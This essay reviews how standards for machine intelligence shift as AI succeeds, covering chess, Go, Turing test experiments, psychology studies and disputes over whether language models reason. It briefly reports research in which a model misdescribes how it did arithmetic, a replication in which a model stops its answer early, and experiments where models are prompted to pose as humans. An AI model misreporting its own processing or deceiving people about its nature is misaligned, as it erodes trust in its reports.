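In July 1997, two months after Kasparov's defeat, George Johnson wrote about Go in the New York Times. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a Go enthusiast, told him that a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat people at the game. Johnson wrote that a computer's victory over a human champion, if it ever happened, would be a sign that AI was truly becoming as good as the real thing.

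In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its designers had trained neural networks on expert games and then on games the program played against itself. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the program searched only a tiny part of the tree of possible moves. This was much closer to the "zeroing in" that Dreyfus had described than anything in Deep Blue, and critics could no longer explain a win by brute force alone.

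Hut admitted that he had been far off. In a follow-up article in April 2016 about the many people behind AlphaGo, Johnson no longer treated the victory as the sign he had described. His reason, that the program depended on so much human work, has some merit, and Chollet makes a general argument of it. But anyone could have said in 1997 that a winning Go program would embody years of work by clever engineers.

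In the documentary *AlphaGo*, Lee recalled thinking of the program as a calculator of probabilities until its 37th move in the second game persuaded him that it was creative. Elsewhere people stopped asking that question. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of research that compares artificial networks with the brain, lists AlphaGo among the systems that reached human performance, after which "questions of human similarity shifted smoothly."

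### What Turing proposed and what he predicted

The Turing test is harder to score, because people have used Turing's name for several standards. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a party game. A man and a woman answer typed questions, the man pretends to be the woman, and an interrogator tries to tell which is which. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. His criterion was whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as in the original game, and he gave no percentage.

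The percentage comes from Turing's forecast, later in the paper, that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) also treats the figure as part of the prediction rather than the criterion. In a BBC discussion recorded in January 1952, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot. So he expected machines to fool a minority of interrogators briefly by about 2000, and to stand a chance under unrestricted questioning no earlier than 2052.

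Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted." He expected machines to widen the meaning of "thinking", which is the opposite of the AI effect.

Turing also did not think that failing the test would show that a machine couldn't think. He granted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason. He called this objection "a very strong one," but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine did well. His sample questions included a chess problem, which the machine solves, a request for a sonnet, which it declines, and an addition, which it gets wrong by a hundred after thirty seconds. Jack Copeland reports in an introduction to Turing's text that Turing's friend Robin Gandy thought he intended the paper mainly as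 "propaganda" to make people take machine intelligence seriously. If Gandy was right, whoever turned the game into an official examination was already replacing Turing's purpose with another.

### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

In 1991 the businessman Hugh Loebner began funding an annual contest based on the Turing test. It gave a bronze medal to the program the judges found most humanlike and reserved larger prizes for one they couldn't tell from a person. No program ever won the larger prizes. The bronze was much easier to win because it went to the best entry each year, however bad the entries were.

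Judges in the contests also mistook people for computers. In the first contest, a judge decided that a woman who talked expertly about Shakespeare was a computer, because no human would know so much. Some people were thus already treating too much knowledge as a sign of a machine, decades before chatbots became fluent. In 2003, at the University of Surrey, both human participants received the verdict "definitely a machine" from at least one judge.

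In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program had passed the Turing test. The program posed as Eugene Goostman, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and convinced a third of its thirty judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers counted anything above 30% as a pass, a threshold they took from Turing's forecast. The program may have fulfilled that forecast, fourteen years late, but Proudfoot denied in IEEE Spectrum that it had passed the test. On Turing's 1950 wording Proudfoot is right, because nobody had shown that judges went wrong as often as they would in a game between two people.

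Critics often complained that Goostman's persona excused its bad English and its ignorance. Turing had allowed this, saying in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like." Critics who wanted to forbid the persona were therefore raising Turing's criterion, although the organisers in Reading had lowered it.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported the first convincing pass of the Turing test in 2025. (This is a different Bergen from the co-author of the Nature comment.) For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), they recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then decided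 which was the person. Across 1,023 games, they counted how often the interrogator picked the machine as the person.

Some systems received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, with some background information. Others were also told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The comparison included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The pair later ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new participants, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

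| System | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% | not tested |

Interrogators who guessed at random would pick the machine half the time, so a machine could pass the Turing test because its interrogators were careless. Jones and Bergen included the chatbot ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators usually identified it as the machine. When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, however, interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. Jones and Bergen infer that the test measures how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human, and that a machine can match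 that idea better than a human does.

The main weakness is the dependence on a persona. Without one, GPT-4.5 did little better than ELIZA, and Jones told *Popular Science* in "ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?" that a key difficulty was "getting [the model] to not do stuff that ChatGPT does." The experimenters had supplied some of the insight into what seems human. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a model with none would fail simply by admitting that it was an AI.

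A Finnish experiment removed most of this help. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that human players got and had the model write its own role prompt. They predicted in a preregistration that it would fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. At the end of 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 got it wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on language did worst, because they took colloquial Finnish for a sign of a person.

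Thirty-six games can't establish much. The confidence interval on the judges' score runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the judges may have done somewhat better than chance. The experiment also didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to test whether the judges could catch any machine. Still, it is some evidence against the objection that machines pass only in short games. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) had reported that GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, failed a three-player test with no time limit, and had suggested that other language models might fail too. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) found that participants in a group version with 17 people and 19 models still sometimes took models for humans.

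After the pass, Jones told Popular Science that the test is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for intelligence." Bergen, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, said that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures" and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, had already described their purpose as measuring how well AI systems fool people. That experiment, first circulated in 2024, used a simpler test in which the judge talks to one partner, and people judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time. Jones and Bergen were therefore not retreating from an earlier claim that passing would show intelligence, and philosophers had raised doubts about the test decades before.

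The new part of their argument came from watching the interrogators. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing had imagined, in only 12% of games, while 61% included small talk. A witness's not knowing something was one of the more reliable reasons for judging it to be human. Some people chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* thought no one should call the result a pass until AI had succeeded under other conditions. Stricter terms existed long before the result, even though the commenter's demand looks like a raised bar. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor's 2002 bet on the test required hours of questioning.

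### Scoring the statements

The table gives scores for the people whose views were recorded both before and after a machine succeeded, and for the Reading organisers, who applied someone else's criterion.

| Who | Before | After | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Machines already think (1957) | Deep Blue thinks (1996) | Kept, on looser terms | After |
| Hofstadter | Beating everyone at chess needs general intelligence (1979) | Chess doesn't need thought, music does (1996) | Dropped one criterion, kept another | After |
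| Kasparov | A pawn sacrifice showed intelligence (1996) | Deep Blue resembles an alarm clock (2010) | Withdrawn | After |
| Davis | Abstraction matters more than winning (1996) | Nothing to retract | Kept | Before |
| Johnson | A win at Go would be a sign of real AI (1997) | No longer so (2016) | Withdrawn | After |
| Lee | AlphaGo only calculates | AlphaGo is creative (2016) | Moved towards the machine | After |
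| Reading organisers | Turing's criterion (1950) | 30% is a pass (2014) | Lowered by different people | Before |
| Jones and Bergen | The test measures imitation (2024) | The same (2026) | Kept | Before |

Hofstadter, Kasparov and Johnson fit the usual story of moving the goalposts, with qualifications in each case. Three in eight is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens, because the written record is selective. Writers reprint Hofstadter's remark about chess because it illustrates the AI effect neatly, but someone whose view stayed the same from 1979 to 1997 gave them nothing to reprint. Reporters also tend to call philosophers after the machine wins. Searle's scorn for Deep Blue is on record, but a newspaper had little reason to ask him in 1985 what he would think of a computer champion.

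Quotations also change as people repeat them. People have turned Dreyfus's report on the programs of 1965 into a prediction, and Turing's forecast into a pass mark for his test. Both errors make the person quoted look more inconsistent or more easily satisfied than he was. Even an accurate collection of quotations would cover only professors, journalists and champions. Turing thought it absurd to settle what "thinking" means by a Gallup poll, but finding out whether the public has changed its mind about the meaning would require repeated polls.

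## Experiments on how people's criteria respond to AI

Experiments are a quicker way than repeated polls to test whether AI changes people's standards. Psychologists randomly assign some people to read about AI and others to read something else, then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups are large and their answers clearly differ, the reading probably caused the difference. Experiments also avoid the selection problem in the written record, because they include the answers of people who didn't change their minds.

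### What people consider essential to being human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford, started from reactions to AlphaGo. Santoro told Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, that people who discussed its victories often sounded defensive and turned to what AI couldn't yet do. He and Monin suspected that this could be explained by social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others. If AI is now one of those other groups, people should respond to its progress by valuing whatever still sets humans apart.

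*The AI Effect* (2023) reports five studies with 5,111 participants. First, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human attributes. They saw only a small gap between humans and AI on ten "shared" attributes, such as using logic, using language, remembering things and recognising faces. They saw a large gap on ten "distinctive" ones, such as being moral, having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love.

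In the main test, half of about 800 people read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Later studies tested whether people react this way to anything non-human that they think of in human terms, and whether participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Monin told Simmons that the ratings rose every time, even when the researchers only mentioned that AI was improving. Simmons does not report the size of the rise. Groups of 400 are large enough to detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider small.

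Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes humans share with AI, but in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they wrote that participants did not come to see these attributes as less essential. The name they gave their result is therefore a little misleading, because participants valued logic as much as before while giving more weight to morality and love. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so logic lost ground only by comparison.

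The attributes that rose resemble what interrogators looked for in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests. In an earlier version of that work, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, they suggested that people may now see social intelligence as the human quality hardest for machines to imitate. Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, so participants today might sort the 20 attributes differently.

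Xu, Li and colleagues did find a downgrade in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (BMC Psychology, 2025). They divided mental abilities into agency, the capacity to think and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. In three experiments, 920 Chinese participants rated abilities such as planning and communication on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

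| Participants | What the groups read | Average for agency | Average for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | Robots such as ChatGPT have remarkable agency | 4.65 | not measured |
| | Nothing | 5.01 | not measured |
| | Robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner have little agency | 5.20 | not measured |
| 350 | Robots have remarkable agency | 4.85 | 6.12 |
| | Robots have little agency | 5.27 | 6.19 |
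| 330 | Robots' behaviour shows humanlike agency | 4.63 | 6.21 |
| | It doesn't, because robots work in a fundamentally different way | 4.84 | 6.16 |

Reading about capable robots rather than simple ones lowered ratings of agency by roughly half a standard deviation but did not change ratings of experience. In contrast, Santoro and Monin found no change in ratings of attributes that AI shares with humans and a rise in ratings of those it lacks.

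Xu and colleagues offer two reasons for the clash. The first is that earlier researchers asked about abilities that people have long credited to machines, such as calculation and detecting sounds, whose ratings were probably low already. The second is that both groups in their own second experiment read about robots, which may have raised the rating of experience in both. The second reason is plausible. The first is weaker, because Santoro and Monin's shared attributes also included logic, language and communication, which are close to what Xu and colleagues call agency. Xu and colleagues also counted morality as agency, while Santoro and Monin counted it as distinctively human.

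A difference in the questions may explain more. Santoro and Monin asked how essential an attribute is to being human, while Xu and colleagues asked whether it is more essential for humans or for robots. Someone who learns that chatbots can plan may decide that planning is more essential for robots than they had thought, which would lower their rating on the second question even if their view of humans stayed the same. Every average for agency also stayed above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average still considered agency more essential for humans.

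Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to a feeling that the line between humans and machines is blurring. In their second experiment, however, this feeling accounted for only about a fifth of the fall (about 0.08 of 0.42 points).

The third experiment bears on the philosophers' dispute about whether behaviour is enough. Everyone read about robots' progress, and half then read that the robots' underlying mechanisms differ fundamentally from ours, which is close to Maudlin's argument against language models. That half rated agency 0.21 points higher than the people who read that robots' behaviour was enough. People who can deny that a machine really has an ability may therefore have less need to stop valuing that ability. Critics who dismiss a machine's performance and critics who drop the criterion may be protecting the same belief in different ways.

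Studies with other designs have found different results. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), participants considered agency and experience less uniquely human after seeing a language model's answers than before, but rated their own agency and experience higher. Whether a trait is uniquely human is mostly a factual question, so the first change could be ordinary learning, and it is compatible with participants caring more about feelings than before. Zhang and colleagues followed Chinese linguistics students through a course in computational linguistics and found no change in how they valued either distinctive or shared attributes. Taking a course lasts far longer than reading a single article, so this result is some reason to doubt that the shifts grow as people learn more. But students who didn't take the course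 were presumably also hearing a lot about AI.

### Expecting machines to find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people assume that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. This assumption can explain, without wounded pride, why people set criteria that they later withdraw. Among humans, someone who solves a hard maths problem can usually solve easy ones, so success on a hard problem is strong evidence of ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence against it.

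The two Harvard economists tested whether people reason about AI in the same way, using 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school assessment. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, against 67% for the average person, but its success on a problem was not correlated with how difficult people found it. The economists then paid participants for accurately predicting how a random person or ChatGPT would do on these problems. For every 10 percentage points of extra difficulty, participants lowered their estimate of a random person's chances by about 6.5 points and their estimate of ChatGPT's by about 3.2, although ChatGPT's actual chances barely changed.

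Participants next saw how ChatGPT had done on a different problem and revised their predictions. A failure lowered their estimates more if people found that problem easy, and a success raised them more if people found it hard. The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now an old model, but it studied people's expectations.

The assumption that tasks have a single order of difficulty could explain both why people treated chess as a test of intelligence and why they later stopped. Before Deep Blue, everyone who played brilliant chess was a capable person, so it seemed that a narrow machine would almost never win. Then a machine won that could not do things any child can do. People who kept the assumption would take those failures as strong evidence against the machine's intelligence and would have to explain away the win. People who gave it up would conclude that winning at chess is weak evidence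 of other abilities. Both groups would have honest reasons to stop using chess as a criterion.

Dreyfuss and Raux didn't ask anyone what would show intelligence, so this extension to the AI effect is an inference. They did test whether people unlearn the assumption. In a second experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 maths problems, one by one, to a human or an AI and saw the result each time. Colours marked the two kinds of problem. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best plan was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which would solve about 14.4 out of 20 on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI got every problem.

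After that feedback, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral black box. With the humanlike AI, 55% found the best plan, while 73% did with the black box. The groups had fewer than 60 people each, so the percentages are rough, but humanlike presentation seems to make a machine's strengths and weaknesses harder to learn.

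Dreyfuss and Raux found that parents lost more trust in a chatbot after odd mistakes than after understandable ones. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. For example, when asked which brand of car seat to buy, the chatbot might explain where to install one, which is an understandable mistake, or recommend a brand of baby food, which is an odd one. Of the parents who saw odd answers, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, against 49% of those who saw understandable mistakes. Critics of AI often cite odd failures, such as a chatbot that passes an MBA course but miscounts the letters in "strawberry". People overreact to such failures when judging whether a chatbot is useful, but they have a better case when judging whether it has *general* intelligence, because a system that fails at many easy things lacks breadth.

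### Creativity

Turing expected machines to widen the meaning of "thinking". In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) looked for a similar change in the word "creative". They counted the phrases "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" in Google's collection of scanned books and in a collection of online news. "Creative AI" became more common in both, and in books it rose sharply from about 2017.

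This is weak evidence that people now credit AI with creativity. Pearson and colleagues admit that some of the writers may have been denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for creative work, just as "creative software" means software for creative work. Books and newspapers mentioned AI far more often over the same years, so the phrase could have spread without any change in what writers believed. The share of mentions of AI that describe it as creative would be a better measure. Both counts stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

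Their evidence from specialists is better. Some philosophers hold that creativity requires conscious intention. Berys Gaut argued in 2010 that someone who knocks over pots of paint and accidentally produces a beautiful picture hasn't been creative. This condition predates current AI systems, so philosophers who use it to exclude them aren't changing their criteria in response to AI. Several other theorists now call AI creative while accepting that it has no intentions. Pearson and colleagues want to drop the condition and treat creativity as an ability to produce things that are new, valuable and surprising, with intention as one sign of that ability, which would make it easier for AI to count as creative.

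In judgments of art, the change seems to go the other way. *Moving the Goal Posts* compared discussions in Reddit art forums and reviews on the website Artnet before and after ChatGPT's release, and found that evaluators later gave more importance to criteria that don't apply to AI. This comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of other changes, but in a preregistered experiment, participants who had first evaluated an AI-made sculpture also gave such criteria more weight when they then rated a human-made one. The experiment is the clearest experimental case of people changing a standard after exposure to AI, although the standard is for good art rather than intelligence.

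Raj, Berg and Seamans found in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* that readers persistently rated creative writing lower when they believed AI had produced it, mainly because it seemed less authentic, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

### Judgments of intelligence itself

None of these experiments asked people what would count as intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* did ask laypeople to rate how intelligent AI will be compared with a human, from much less to much more. A low rating could reflect either a demanding standard for intelligence or a poor opinion of AI, and the rating alone doesn't show which. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) questioned researchers, but only at one date.

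These experiments gave laypeople a questionnaire minutes after they read an article, so the results may not generalise to experts who revise a criterion over years. Experts who have published a criterion have a reputation to protect, and so a motive to explain away their mistakes. They also know more about how the machine works, which gives them better reasons to revise. Most participants had probably never stated a criterion, so they had nothing to withdraw.

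In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that one man might consider a machine intelligent and another might not, because the second man "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) interprets this as anticipating the AI effect. Researchers could test Turing's idea by asking people to name a test of intelligence, showing them a machine that passes it, explaining to only half of them how the machine works, and then asking everyone whether the test still counts. The third experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closest, but they told participants only that robots work differently, and asked what is essential to humans.

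## Experiments on whether language models reason or understand

Unlike the laypeople in those experiments, many researchers who doubt that language models reason or understand have published a criterion and then tested models against it. Their papers tend to claim both that a model fails a certain test and that it doesn't reason or understand. A score can settle the first claim, but the second also depends on what reasoning or understanding is and whether the test measures it.

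Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, separates performance, which is how well a system does on a particular test, from capability, the hidden ability that produces the score. Evaluators have to infer capability from results on many tasks, which requires knowing what makes each task hard. A low score can mislead as easily as a high one. Burden's example is a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test because it can't read.

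### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands and knows no English taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. It manages small talk, but when the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

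Bender and Koller defined understanding as the ability to get from words to what a speaker means by them, which usually involves things outside language. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn this. To illustrate, they gave GPT-2, then a leading language model, a plea for help from someone being chased by a bear, and got useless replies. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", and they argued that no pure language model could do such arithmetic.

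The arithmetic prediction failed within the year. GPT-3, which was also trained only on text, added two-digit numbers correctly every time in OpenAI's tests when its prompt included some worked examples. Later models also give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had read only the chat of two islanders, but language models are trained on millions of descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons, and these turned out to contain much more information about the world than the thought experiment allowed for.

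The argument about meaning is harder to refute, because if meaning is by definition a link to something outside the text, good answers don't prove that a model has it. Bender and Koller also restricted their claim to systems trained on form alone, while companies now also train chatbots on images, human ratings and the results of running code. With that restriction, the claim could still be true, but it no longer predicts that the models people use will fail at any particular task.

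The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. They described a language model as stitching together sequences of words according to how they combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. Most of the paper was about the drawbacks of very large models, such as energy use, biased training data and readers who find meaning in fluent nonsense. The paper proposed no test of understanding. People later used the phrase for a stronger claim, that models can only repeat or reshuffle what they have read, which can be tested on new problems.

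By 2023, researchers were split over whether language models could understand language. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, a review by Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, cited a survey of language researchers in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. It also described a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT came close to human scores. Other researchers found that BERT was relying on cue words such as "not", and when they removed the cues, its score fell to chance.

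Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that people understand through concepts they can apply after very little experience, while language models may get a different kind of competence from enormous numbers of statistical patterns. They wanted tests that could distinguish such kinds of understanding. They openly replaced a yes-or-no criterion with several, and the BERT case gave them a reason to do so.

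### Looking inside the models

If understanding depends on how a system produces its answers, as Ned Block's lookup machine suggests, researchers should examine the processing. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022. They trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. A separate program, called a probe, learned to work out from the model's internal activity which squares held which pieces. To test whether the model used this information, they altered the activity to represent a different board, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on that board.

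So a system trained only on form can build a usable picture of what the form describes, at least in a small closed game. But good predictions don't guarantee such a picture. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a model on New York taxi routes. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the street map implied by its directions contained streets that couldn't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the share of valid routes fell to about two thirds.

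In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model added two numbers by estimating the sum and working out the last digit separately. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

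The model's explanation of its own arithmetic was therefore wrong, although its answer was right. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reviews other work in which models' written reasoning doesn't reflect the computation behind their answers, and reports that the mismatch can be worse in larger models. A model's explanation is thus poor evidence of whether it reasons. The studies of internal activity are better evidence, but each covers a narrow task, often in a small model, and they have found both real structure and shallow shortcuts.

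### School maths with the numbers changed

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school maths problems that need only the four basic operations. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of them. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, suspected that some of the questions had been in the models' training data. They defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a *novel* goal, so memorised solutions wouldn't count.

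In "GSM-Symbolic" (2024), researchers at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. They made other versions harder by adding conditions, and others misleading by adding a detail that sounds relevant but isn't. In one misleading problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

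The table shows the percentage of questions that five of the 25 models answered correctly.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

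Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models couldn't do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitated reasoning steps from their training data. They thought neither extra examples nor fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task) would easily solve the problem.

The evidence from changing names and numbers in test questions is weak. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that the score on the original 100 questions comes from a small sample. A model that gets 93% of such questions right will get at least 96 out of 100 about one time in six by luck. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix that they disagreed with the statistical assumptions behind this objection, but accepted that the drops in score are not significant under those assumptions.

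Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the smaller, openly available models. After accounting for the similarity among the 50 versions of each question, they found a significant change in performance for only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said the ranges were closely matched. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt wordings. The models may still have been affected, since a test with 100 templates can miss a small drop, but these results leave little support for a general conclusion about reasoning.

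The irrelevant details had a much larger effect, but Długosz and colleagues didn't examine them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a blog post, describes a retest in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer Claude models. Apple hadn't released its misleading questions, so the testers had a language model write 945 new ones, and the tested models' scores again fell sharply. A second language model then kept only the 117 questions whose added details it judged truly irrelevant. On those, scores fell by no more than two points, which the testers couldn't distinguish from no drop.

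For example, the testers removed a question about basketball in which reviewers later reclassified three of the baskets as two-pointers. A sensible reader might well change the total. But the filter is a weakness of the retest, because a language model that misreads questions in the same way as the models under test would call the questions they got wrong "ambiguous". When the testers used another model as judge, it kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%. The kiwi question also seems clear enough, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi. The 2024 models probably made some real mistakes and some reasonable guesses about why a question would include the detail.

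Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't expect so much variation from a pupil who understood the maths, but they compared the models with an imagined pupil. Real pupils also get distracted. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary school children that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six worked out an age from those numbers.

Apple researchers later treated the weakness as something that training could reduce. *AbstRaL* uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to teach models to extract the abstract structure of a problem. It then tests them on reworded problems and problems with added distractions. This approach is hard to reconcile with the 2024 suggestion that the failures were too fundamental for further training to fix.

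### The Tower of Hanoi

Much of the same Apple group then tested "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). This time they used puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. The GSM-Symbolic paper had already mentioned applying known steps to larger inputs as part of reasoning, so the group had this criterion before the reasoning models did well.

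In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs, and the player has to move it to another peg. Only one disk can move at a time, and no disk can sit on a smaller one. Before the largest of n disks can move, the n − 1 disks above it have to go to the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to sit on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves,

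$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1, \quad M(1) = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad M(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

Solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 31 moves with five disks, 255 with eight, 1,023 with ten and 32,767 with fifteen. The rule for choosing each move is equally simple at every size.

The Apple group had each model list its moves, and a simulator checked them one by one, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time. The reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and was soon close to zero. Near that point, the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Claude also failed a puzzle in which three pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, which takes only 11 crossings. The group suggested that current approaches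 might be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, made three main objections. The first was that the list of moves for 15 disks is longer than the models could write. Each move takes about 10 tokens, the word fragments in which models write, so the list takes some 328,000 tokens, while the models' limit was 64,000. The second was that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the Apple group had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. The third was that the test measured whether models would write out long lists. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for reliable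 statistics.

The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and the Apple group dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs, along with the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Its main results still hold after both changes, because the list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens and three pairs can cross the river. Lawsen accepted that accuracy collapsed well before the token limit and suggested that models chose to stop early, citing a replication in which one model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long.

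Small errors that add up might explain the results better, but they don't account for all of the data. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time completes 31 moves 86% of the time, 255 moves 28% of the time and 1,023 moves less than 1% of the time, which looks like a sudden collapse on a graph. The Apple group reported that the first mistake typically came around move 40 with eight disks and within the first 100 moves with ten. A model that made mistakes that often would also fail the five-disk puzzle between a quarter and half of the time, and Claude hardly ever did. Larger puzzles seem to have made even the early moves less reliable, which is a real weakness in following a simple procedure.

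Whether a program should count as a solution depends on what the test is meant to measure. The Apple group replied that the solution to the Tower of Hanoi is so well known that models could have memorised the program. It compared this to a student who solves an integral with software, which doesn't show an understanding of calculus. This is a fair reason to exclude programs, but the test then measures whether a model can write out every step of a long procedure. Few people could do that for 255 moves without a mistake, though the group didn't test people.

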